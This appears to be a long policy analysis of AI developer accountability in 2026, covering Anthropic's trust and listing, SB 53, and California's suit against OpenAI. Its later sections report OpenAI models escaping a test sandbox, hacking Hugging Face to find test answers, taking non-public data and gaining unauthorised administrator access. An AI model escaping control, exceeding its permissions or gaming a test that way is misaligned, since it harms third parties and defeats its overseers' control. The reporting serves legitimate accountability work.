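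Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* called the arrangement experimental and said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow as the trust gained board seats. Because Anthropic did not say how large it was, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a LessWrong forum post, questioned whether the trust had any real power.

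Later reports put the threshold at 85%. At that level, holders of slightly more than 15% of the votes could protect the trust by withholding their support, so it would be fairly safe from a revolt by some of the investors. How safe depends on whose votes count. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, another LessWrong post, found voting thresholds for changing the trust's rights in an earlier version of the company's charter. By October 2026, loops could find nothing in the charter that allowed the trustees to be bypassed. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes. From this, loops inferred that any power to override the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

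Anthropic did not publish the trust's rules until shortly before its listing. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described them as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements with the prospectus, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

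*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the prospectus, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. In 2023 the trust's designers described a safeguard held by shareholders generally, including outside investors, but on thezvi's reading the people who can now override the trust are mostly the people it oversees. Lichtenberg also reports that the trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

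The employees' Class E votes limit the founders' power, at least on paper. These votes depend almost entirely on how much stock each employee has pledged to charity, so the employees with the most say have given up the most money. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. If they thought the founders wanted to dismantle the trust for commercial reasons, they could refuse to approve it, and unlike OpenAI's staff in November 2023, they would not have to threaten to resign. But employees who leave to work for a competitor, even in protest, lose their Class E stock and the votes that come with it, and the whole class expires when the founders' share does.

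### What the trust has done

So far the trust has mainly chosen directors. Anthropic had planned for it to elect a growing number of them over several years. On 14 April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now held a majority of board seats. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, said the trust had "kinda" met its target of electing a majority by September 2027.

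The majority lasted a few weeks. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May, leaving three directors from the trust and three from other shareholders. The trustees could have replaced him under the charter without asking the founders, but they had still not done so on 7 October, when loops wrote that they "should really get on filling that vacant seat". They left the trust's most important power unused for more than four months, shortly before the listing made that power conditional on the founders' consent. The trustees may have struggled to find a suitable candidate, but they have not explained the delay.

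The trustees are distinguished, but few are known for work on AI safety. They include the physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October 2026, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the national security expert Richard Fontaine (CNA, *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*). Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was an early trustee but left in 2024. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The directors it has chosen also fit that description. Narasimhan has taken more than 35 new medicines through development and approval. That experience is useful for judging when a risky product is ready, but he would still depend on Anthropic's staff to tell him what a model can do.

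The trust also advises Anthropic. The company has to notify it before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives its directors time to object. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations that would use it to secure their own software. The trust reportedly had a part in that decision, but it must have been advisory, since Anthropic says in the prospectus that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Anthropic's executives also had strong reasons of their own to be careful with such a model. Counting the trust as an effective enforcer here would require evidence that the executives had wanted a wider release and that the trustees talked them out of it.

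Changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy are a better test, because the trust has a defined role in them. The board must consult the trust before approving each change, but the trustees cannot veto it. When Anthropic weakened the policy in February 2026, the trust's directors did not yet have a majority, so they could not have blocked the change alone. They held three of the six occupied seats when Anthropic issued the July version.

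The trustees apparently made no public objection on either occasion. They may have agreed with the changes, as Williams and Freund of GovAI largely did, or they may have objected in private and lost. If they agreed, the episode is little evidence of what would happen in a real dispute. But it does show that Anthropic can rewrite its most important safety commitment without the consent of the body it created to protect its mission.

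The trust's one regular chance to address the public is Anthropic's Public Benefit Report (Anthropic, 2026), which the company intends to publish every year. The trustees wrote the closing commentary, a few pages that are the only part by anyone outside management. In the rest of the report, Anthropic chose the measures of success and assessed itself against them. The trustees could use their commentary to record a disagreement.

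### Suing over the public benefit

The listing made it much easier for shareholders to sue over Anthropic's purpose. While a company is private, section 367 of Delaware's corporation law requires the plaintiffs to hold 2% of its shares. At a valuation of $1.75 trillion, that is $35 billion of stock, which only a few founders and very large investors could put together.

Now that Anthropic is listed, $2 million of stock is enough. At $83 a share, that is about 24,100 shares, or roughly a millionth of the company. A pension fund or a well-paid employee could qualify alone, and 200 people with $10,000 each could qualify together.

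Shareholders would find such a suit hard to win. Under section 365, directors satisfy their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that read the test results, heard the case for waiting and released the model anyway would usually meet this standard. The plaintiffs must normally have owned their shares when the board made the decision, which rules out buying stock to challenge an old one. In most cases they must also persuade the judge that the board cannot be trusted to decide whether the company should sue.

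The law also makes it as easy for a shareholder to complain that Anthropic gave up too much profit for safety as that it gave up too little. Delaware's courts have hardly begun to define how bad the balance must be for either complaint to succeed.

It seems the trust cannot bring such a suit itself. It owns a single share, which has no economic rights and cannot be sold, so it falls far short of both the 2% and $2 million thresholds. Although the trust has the clearest duty to care about the balance, it would have to act through its directors or find a friendly shareholder to bring one.

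Shareholders may do better with an older kind of claim, which doesn't require them to hold a minimum stake. Directors of Delaware companies must make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most central to their business. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court allowed shareholders of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, to sue directors who hadn't set up a board-level system for overseeing food safety before a listeria outbreak killed three people. Boeing's shareholders brought a similar case over two crashes of its 737 MAX, which settled for $237.5 million. For a frontier developer, the equivalent would be a board that never asked whether its models could escape their test environments. But these cases come after the disaster, and a board that holds regular safety briefings can usually defend itself even if it makes poor decisions.

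### False statements to investors

Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors who buy shares in a US public offering can recover their losses from the company if the prospectus contained a materially false statement or left out something needed to keep it from being misleading. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The directors and the banks that sold the shares are also liable unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care.

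A different law covers what Anthropic tells the market from then on, whether in an annual report, a blog post or its safety framework. Investors who sue under it must show that the company lied or was reckless about the truth, and that they lost money when the truth came out. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of stock markets, can bring its own case without showing that anyone lost money. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle the commission's charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX.

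Suppose Anthropic said it had tested a model for a dangerous capability before release, when it had skipped the test. Before the listing, the public could have done little but complain. Now, if the shares fell when this became public, thousands of investors would have a financial reason to sue, and specialised law firms would compete to represent them. A 5% fall would reduce Anthropic's market value by $87.5 billion. Only people who had bought at the inflated price could claim, and they would recover a fraction of that amount, but it could still be more than most regulatory fines.

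This means a company that writes its own safety framework cannot safely tell investors it is keeping a promise when it is not, though it can still amend the promise before breaking it.

However, the threat of investor lawsuits works only against statements specific enough to be false. Judges tend to dismiss suits over vague claims, such as a commitment to responsible development, and Anthropic hedged its larger claims. It told investors it could not assure them that it would achieve its purpose, as the Los Angeles Times noted, and warned that advanced AI could pose existential risks. A developer worried about lawsuits can promise even less. It can also release a dangerous model without breaking its legal duties to investors if it has described the danger accurately.

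Gadinis expects the listing to do more good through disclosure than through lawsuits. He told the Associated Press that investors and analysts will ask questions, and that companies answer them partly to win trust. Some disclosure has already happened, since the trust agreement became public only because Anthropic wanted to sell shares.

### The case for shutting investors out

Gadinis illustrated what Anthropic is trying to avoid with Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter, which was far more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth. Gadinis said the directors' duty to shareholders would have made the offer very hard to refuse, even if they had believed Musk was the wrong person to run the company. Anthropic's directors are allowed to turn down such an offer for the sake of the company's purpose, and the founders' 50.1% prevents angry shareholders from replacing them for doing so.

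The same protection applies if Anthropic decides to hold back a model. Anthropic warns investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for its mission, and a fund that dislikes this can only sell its shares. Anthropic has shown some willingness to accept losses on principle, most visibly in its dispute with the Pentagon. If investor pressure is the main danger to safety, Anthropic's structure deals with it about as well as company law allows.

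But outside investors sometimes push for more caution, and founders who control the vote can ignore them as easily as they can ignore investors who want more profit. At Meta, whose founder also controls the vote, shareholder activists tried for years to raise children's safety at the annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, The Straits Times reports.

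thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up the building of better AI. Founders who believe this may hurry even without pressure from shareholders. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

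How good the arrangement is therefore depends mostly on the founders' judgment. If it stays sound, the structure protects it from people who would trade safety for a better quarter. If it fails, three directors can object, and after that there are only lawsuits. The trust would become more powerful once enough founders had left. Investors would still find it hard to take over, because the board would then become staggered, with only some of the directors up for election each year, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

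### Suppliers that are also investors

Amazon and Google have influence over Anthropic that its public shareholders lack, because they not only own stock in the company but also supply the computing power it needs to train and run its models. According to the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic must pay a SpaceX subsidiary $120.5 billion, Google $114.5 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion under contracts it cannot cancel.

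Google and Amazon have little say as shareholders, because their Class N stock has no general vote, and Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%. Their power would come from withholding chips, cloud capacity or money. In Austin's terms, a threat to cut off something Anthropic already depends on would be a command, regardless of the shareholder's voting rights. Whether a supplier could lawfully carry out such a threat depends on contracts that Anthropic has published only with large parts blacked out.

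The disclosed terms of Anthropic's funding reward growth. Rijo found that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, though the targets are secret. Other funding depends on how many chips are delivered. If Anthropic held back a profitable model for six months, it might miss a target and receive less money, while still owing suppliers for computers it was not fully using. But it had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, so it could afford a pause of some length.

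The companies that supply Anthropic's computing power have little reason to demand that it stop for safety's sake. They earn more when Anthropic uses more computing power, and their stakes gain value when it grows. Google and SpaceX also build competing models. If either demanded a stop, people would reasonably suspect it of trying to slow a competitor, and competition authorities might investigate.

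A contract could let a supplier penalize Anthropic for breaking a safety commitment. The chipmaker Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent for equipment. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, but any issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period" carry 13%. On the full $42 billion, the difference is nearly $1.7 billion a year. A lender could attach a similar penalty to a breach of Anthropic's safety framework and have an independent evaluator decide whether a breach had occurred. No such clause is publicly known, and no supplier has publicly threatened to withhold anything from Anthropic over a safety commitment.

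## California's transparency law and the complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has allowed only California's attorney general to fine a large frontier developer for breaking its own published safety framework. The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaking the law several times, first over a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. By early December, Attorney General Rob Bonta had not publicly brought a case under SB 53.

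### What the law requires

SB 53 was based on promises that the companies had already made, and a California State Senate press release said that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" to create a level playing field. The bill's text, held in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the precautions to take when a model reaches them, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer chooses the thresholds and the precautions.

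The framework must address "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

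A developer may change its framework at any time. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can apparently relax a rule up to a month before explaining why.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The public cannot obtain those summaries, because the act exempts them from California's public records law. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, though the act excuses a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith.

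A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The act recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model and a person dies or is injured.
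- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to produce that behaviour.

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face without triggering any of these duties, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The first three kinds of incident require physical injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth comes closer, but it has so many conditions that a developer could easily argue an escape fell outside it. OpenAI had opposed SB 53's predecessor, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. It proposed covering conduct that could break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, a description that closely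 matches the Hugging Face attack.

### Protection for whistleblowers

The act protects whistleblowers who are "covered employees", meaning those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or another covered employee with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

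An employee who suffers retaliation for making a report can sue the company directly. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. A judge who finds reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred can order temporary relief, and an appeal does not suspend the order. The employee can also recover legal fees.

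These remedies are strong but cover few people. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. An engineer who finds a problem outside her job has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

The list of permitted recipients also does not include outside evaluators or journalists. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI fired him over his communications with METR. If he had gone to the attorney general instead, and his job made him a covered employee, OpenAI would have found his dismissal much harder to defend.

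### One enforcer and one penalty

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a forbidden statement, or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue to recover the penalty. This presumably suits developers, since competitors and class-action lawyers cannot litigate every sentence of a framework. But it also means that a watchdog with good evidence can only complain, and that enforcement depends on one elected official's priorities.

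The act's penalty section covers only large developers. Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less must still report incidents and publish basic information about new models, but they face no penalty under the act if they don't. Austin called a law of this kind, which imposes a duty without a sanction, an "imperfect law".

The penalty section also does not let the attorney general ask a judge to halt a release. The act lets an employee get an injunction to stop retaliation, but the attorney general, who enforces the rest of it, would need another law to get a dangerous model withdrawn.

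New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, has much the same design as California's law. CSIS found that it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, but has no whistleblower protection. Legislators removed a requirement for outside evaluation from both bills before they became law, while Illinois kept one. Gallagher, of the Midas Project, doubts that audits would achieve much by themselves, because an auditor who checks a company against an undemanding framework will probably find that it complied.

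### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes software and carries out long programming tasks, in early February 2026. Its safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), called this the first launch OpenAI was treating as "High" for cybersecurity. A model at that level can, for example, automate whole cyberattacks against reasonably well-defended targets.

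A table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines a High risk rating and lists the safeguards the company requires at that level. For cybersecurity, these include safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means a model acting against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards.

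OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cybersecurity skills with "long-range autonomy", the ability to pursue a long series of actions without human direction. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the system card. OpenAI also said that tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

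The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appear in the table's column describing the risk, but the safeguard has no such condition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

He somewhat overstates the case. The sentence about autonomy explains how a model might get past OpenAI's monitoring, the danger that misalignment safeguards are meant to address, so it is reasonable to connect the two. A second table, on capabilities that OpenAI is still researching, also requires a report on misalignment safeguards when a model is rated High in any main category. This requirement is in the row for long-range autonomy, and one can read it as applying to every High model or only to those with that autonomy. On balance, the plain wording of the safeguard favours the Midas Project, but a judge could rule either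 way.

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company still has to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Gallagher adds that OpenAI says in the system card's introduction that it is "activating associated safeguards", but concedes on a later page that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

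Some details of the law would help the attorney general. The good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not a failure to follow the framework, so an honest misreading could still be a violation, though probably a less severe one. The act also requires judges to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. But the disputed safeguard applies to large-scale internal use, so he would have to show how widely OpenAI's staff had used the model, which the public does not know.

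OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending its framework. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its plan and change it as needed. If OpenAI had added the condition about autonomy in the week of the release and published a justification within 30 days, it could have released the same model with much less legal risk.

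Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In the autumn it served OpenAI with a subpoena over cybersecurity incidents. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the office is monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. It lists much of Bonta's work on AI but no action under SB 53. Bonta sued OpenAI in November under older laws.

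He may have investigated or warned OpenAI privately. He may also have thought that a dispute over one sentence in a table would make a poor first case, because losing it could encourage developers to write vaguely. Ten months after the complaint, no court had decided what the sentence meant.

### Two frameworks side by side

In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as its framework under SB 53. Until then the Preparedness Framework had been the obvious candidate for that role, and the February complaint treated it as legally binding. As Nolan reports it, OpenAI's answer addressed what the Preparedness Framework required, not whether SB 53 covered it. If the same dispute arose today, the Preparedness Framework would probably count only as a voluntary promise.

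| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
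| Highest level of capability | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No automatic halt; no deployment while OpenAI judges the remaining risk unacceptable |
| Models that staff use internally | Safeguards required for some internal use and, at the highest level, during development | Covered "in some cases" |
| Outside experts | OpenAI works with third parties, as Not For Private Gain reads it | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |

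OpenAI's newer document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is broader in some ways. It applies to smaller disasters, has a category for loss of control, and covers manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025 (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). But it describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and sets no tiers for it.

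The rules for handling a dangerous model matter more. Both documents define the highest cybersecurity level almost identically, but only the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to stop development when a model reaches it. When OpenAI suspended internal work on Astra in August 2026, it was keeping a voluntary promise. If it had continued, Bonta would have had little basis for action under SB 53.

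Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a "watered-down" version of the older one. Its reviewers also noted in September that OpenAI had not updated the Preparedness Framework for 17 months, despite promising to review it at least once a year. The framework was meant to specify safeguards for the most dangerous models before one arrived, but OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity before specifying them. These lapses would be hard to penalise under SB 53 because the act does not cover the framework.

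OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and the newer document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. OpenAI also wants the Preparedness Framework to advance the science of managing severe risks, so that framework may use different definitions.

This explanation is somewhat persuasive. If a company could be fined whenever it fell short of an ambitious goal, its lawyers would advise it not to publish the goal. A separate legal document lets it keep making demanding promises, but a regulator cannot enforce those promises, as is the case with Anthropic's two documents. Anthropic published its compliance document just before SB 53 took effect, so it never faced the question OpenAI faced in February.

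Both effects follow from the law's design, because SB 53 penalises a developer for missing its own standard and sets no minimum. Suppose one company promises to halt development at a certain threshold, and another promises only to consider its options at that point. If both continue past the threshold, only the first has broken the law. Gallagher would rather have an independent body write the standards under government oversight, as with US accounting rules. She acknowledges Dean Ball's opposing argument that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to settle the best standards now.

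The Preparedness Framework still has some legal force because SB 53 bans developers from making misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, whichever document the statements appear in. If OpenAI knowingly and falsely claimed to have followed the framework, Bonta could seek a penalty for the claim, but not for the breach itself.

OpenAI has already faced a complaint under the newer framework, which sets up three tiers of risk. In September 2026 the Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI had published no tier for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had assessed both models under the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied.

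OpenAI can point out that its framework promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. But the framework also says that OpenAI currently estimates the risk of losing control. If OpenAI made that estimate for GPT-6 Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the result when it released the model. If it made no estimate, it didn't follow the practice it described. This looks like a stronger case than the one in February, because it depends less on the meaning of a single phrase.

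### How much a $1 million penalty deters

Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. That is about $62,500 a minute, so the maximum penalty for one violation equals about 16 minutes of revenue.

It is fairer to compare the penalty with what a company gains by breaking its framework. Suppose a required test would delay a new model by a week, and the model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 5%. The delay would cost about $31.5 million in sales. If the company saw a 20% chance that the attorney general would sue and win, one maximum penalty would have an expected cost of $200,000. At those odds, he would have to seek the maximum penalty for about 158 separate violations for the expected cost to equal the lost sales.

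Lost sales overstate the loss, since serving customers costs money and some of them would buy a week later. But even if the delay cost only a tenth as much, he would need 16 violations. SB 53 does not say how to count violations. The total could rise quickly if each day or each missing safeguard counted separately, but no court has ruled on this.

OpenAI's spending on security suggests that other pressures matter more to it than a $1 million fine. After the Hugging Face attack, it said that stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Fortune, 2026). It gave no figure, but a company is unlikely to accept such costs just to avoid that fine.

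A court ruling that a developer had broken a safety law could hurt the developer more than the fine, particularly with customers such as banks and governments that need to justify their choice of supplier. Accusations alone seem to do much less damage. OpenAI drew bad publicity over GPT-5.3-Codex in February and, if the Midas Project is right, then released several models without assessments its new framework called for.

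A safety framework can also become evidence in a case under another law. In his November suit over the Hugging Face attack, Bonta called OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He asked the judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he called risky. SB 53's penalty section provides neither remedy. Promises that OpenAI leaves out of its SB 53 framework could still help him win such a case.

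## California's lawsuit against OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its models' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to test its models more safely. OpenAI had already paused some of its training twice, so the suit cannot have caused those pauses, although the prospect of a suit may have contributed.

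### How the attack came to light

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the company had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, to see their full ability. The test ran in a supposedly isolated environment, but the models got out, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. By OpenAI's account, they reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke into its systems, though nobody had told them to attack another company.

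Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. It disclosed the breach on 16 July, counting more than 17,000 automated actions, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The California Attorney General alleges in his complaint that hundreds of agents (AI programs acting without step-by-step human direction) took part over about two and a half days. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of them until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

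No law required OpenAI to tell the public. California officials concluded that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report to the state, according to Mission Local. When KQED wrote about the attack in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed a failure to contain a model. Other developers may have had similar failures without disclosing them. OpenAI might not have known about this one if Hugging Face had been less alert.

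### From inquiry to lawsuit

Bonta opened a formal investigation in early September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. He told a conference that month that he was also examining Anthropic (TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*).

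Around the end of September, Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. The California Attorney General's Office said the subpoena covered the Hugging Face attack and other cybersecurity incidents and risks. OpenAI then admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but Bonta alleges that it refused to give details of every incident. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) quotes Bonta as saying that OpenAI instead sent public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

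OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to. Companies often dispute how much a subpoena entitles the state to see, and no judge has ruled on this dispute. The lawsuit should help Bonta learn more either way, because each side in a civil suit can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a party that refuses. Elon Musk's suit brought out testimony about OpenAI's safety committee in this way.

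Bonta sued OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation. He also listed 100 unnamed defendants, a standard device that lets a plaintiff add people or companies later.

### Unfair competition and public nuisance

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and a plaintiff needs to prove only one of the three. Despite the law's name, the plaintiff does not have to show that a competitor was harmed. Attorney General Bonta had warned the industry about the law in 2025, when his office's *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* told developers that legislators had written it in deliberately broad language.

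A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law, such as one against entering computer systems without permission. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that the attack would probably count as a federal crime if a foreign state had carried it out. But such a law is hard to apply to OpenAI because computer crime laws generally punish people who break in knowingly, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about the attack while it was happening. A court would have to decide whether OpenAI is legally responsible for what its models were trying to do, and there is almost no precedent for that.

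The fraud branch avoids this problem because it concerns what OpenAI told people. Bonta says OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. He alleges that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. If he can prove this, the assurances were misleading. Under California law the state only has to show that a statement was likely to deceive members of the public, not that a customer relied on it and lost money.

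Bonta also uses OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, to argue that the attack was foreseeable and that the company knowingly tested dangerous models. A developer's warnings about a risk therefore give a plaintiff evidence that it knew, and its assurances that the risk is under control become evidence of deception if they turn out to be wrong. Lawyers may well advise developers to say less. The state can partly prevent this by requiring disclosure, as SB 53 does, but it cannot require developers to be candid about everything a court might later find relevant.

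OpenAI could plausibly answer the fraud claim by arguing that these statements were about its research and not about anything it sold. Customers who pay for ChatGPT probably do not choose it because of how OpenAI isolates its experiments. The argument is weaker for banks or government departments, which do ask how a supplier manages security.

The second claim is public nuisance, an old area of law that covers harms like polluted rivers and blocked roads. A public nuisance substantially and unreasonably interferes with a right shared by a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that agents escaping from OpenAI's tests endanger anyone who relies on a networked computer. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state's fears include interference with power grids and hospitals.

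Much of this harm has not happened, and Hugging Face is only one company, so Bonta needs the other incidents to show a danger to the public. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, he alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack. He also cites agents that gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Neither example shows direct harm to the Californian public, but both make such harm more plausible.

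The court will also have to weigh the danger of the testing against its usefulness. OpenAI cannot learn whether a model is dangerously good at hacking without letting it try to hack, so some of these tests make the public safer. Bonta argues that the company should have contained the tests properly. He compared AI to cars and toys, which manufacturers may not build or test in ways that can hurt people without proper safeguards.

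States' nuisance suits against modern industries have had very different results. In 2014 a California judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion towards removing lead paint from homes, because they had promoted it while knowing it was poisonous. An appeals court narrowed the order, and the companies settled for $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a lawful product. The California case is the more useful precedent for Bonta because it binds courts in his state and depended on what the companies knew.

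### Why Bonta did not lead with SB 53 or the 2025 memorandum

The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on nuisance. In his introduction, Bonta mentions neither SB 53 nor the 2025 memorandum in which OpenAI made safety commitments to him. Yet he accuses the company of breaking "its own internal policies", which is close to what SB 53 forbids.

The attorney general probably didn't choose the Unfair Competition Law over SB 53 because of the fines, since the maximum penalty for one violation is 400 times higher under SB 53. But SB 53 would not let him seek an order changing how OpenAI tests its models, and state officials had already decided that the attack was not a reportable incident. The framework that OpenAI designated under the act covers models in internal use only "in some cases", so he would have had to argue that it applied. SB 53's good-faith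 exception could also have defeated a claim about misleading statements, whereas a company can violate the Unfair Competition Law without meaning to deceive anyone.

The memorandum would also have been an awkward basis for the suit. Its safety clauses mostly concern who makes decisions and what they may consider, so Bonta would have had to prove, for example, that directors had put profit first or that OpenAI had bypassed its Safety and Security Committee. Directors who meant well could still have overseen a badly built test environment. The promise to give his office timely information looks more useful, since he now accuses OpenAI of withholding it. He may not have wanted to cite that promise because people would then ask whether the agreement he negotiated had worked.

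Both documents are relevant to the suit. A breach of SB 53 could count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law, and plaintiffs can usually amend a complaint as they learn more. The memorandum could help show what OpenAI's leaders had promised to oversee.

### Penalties, profits and an injunction

Bonta is asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The law does not define a violation precisely, so the total depends heavily on what the judge counts as a violation.

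| What counts as a violation | Number | Maximum for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
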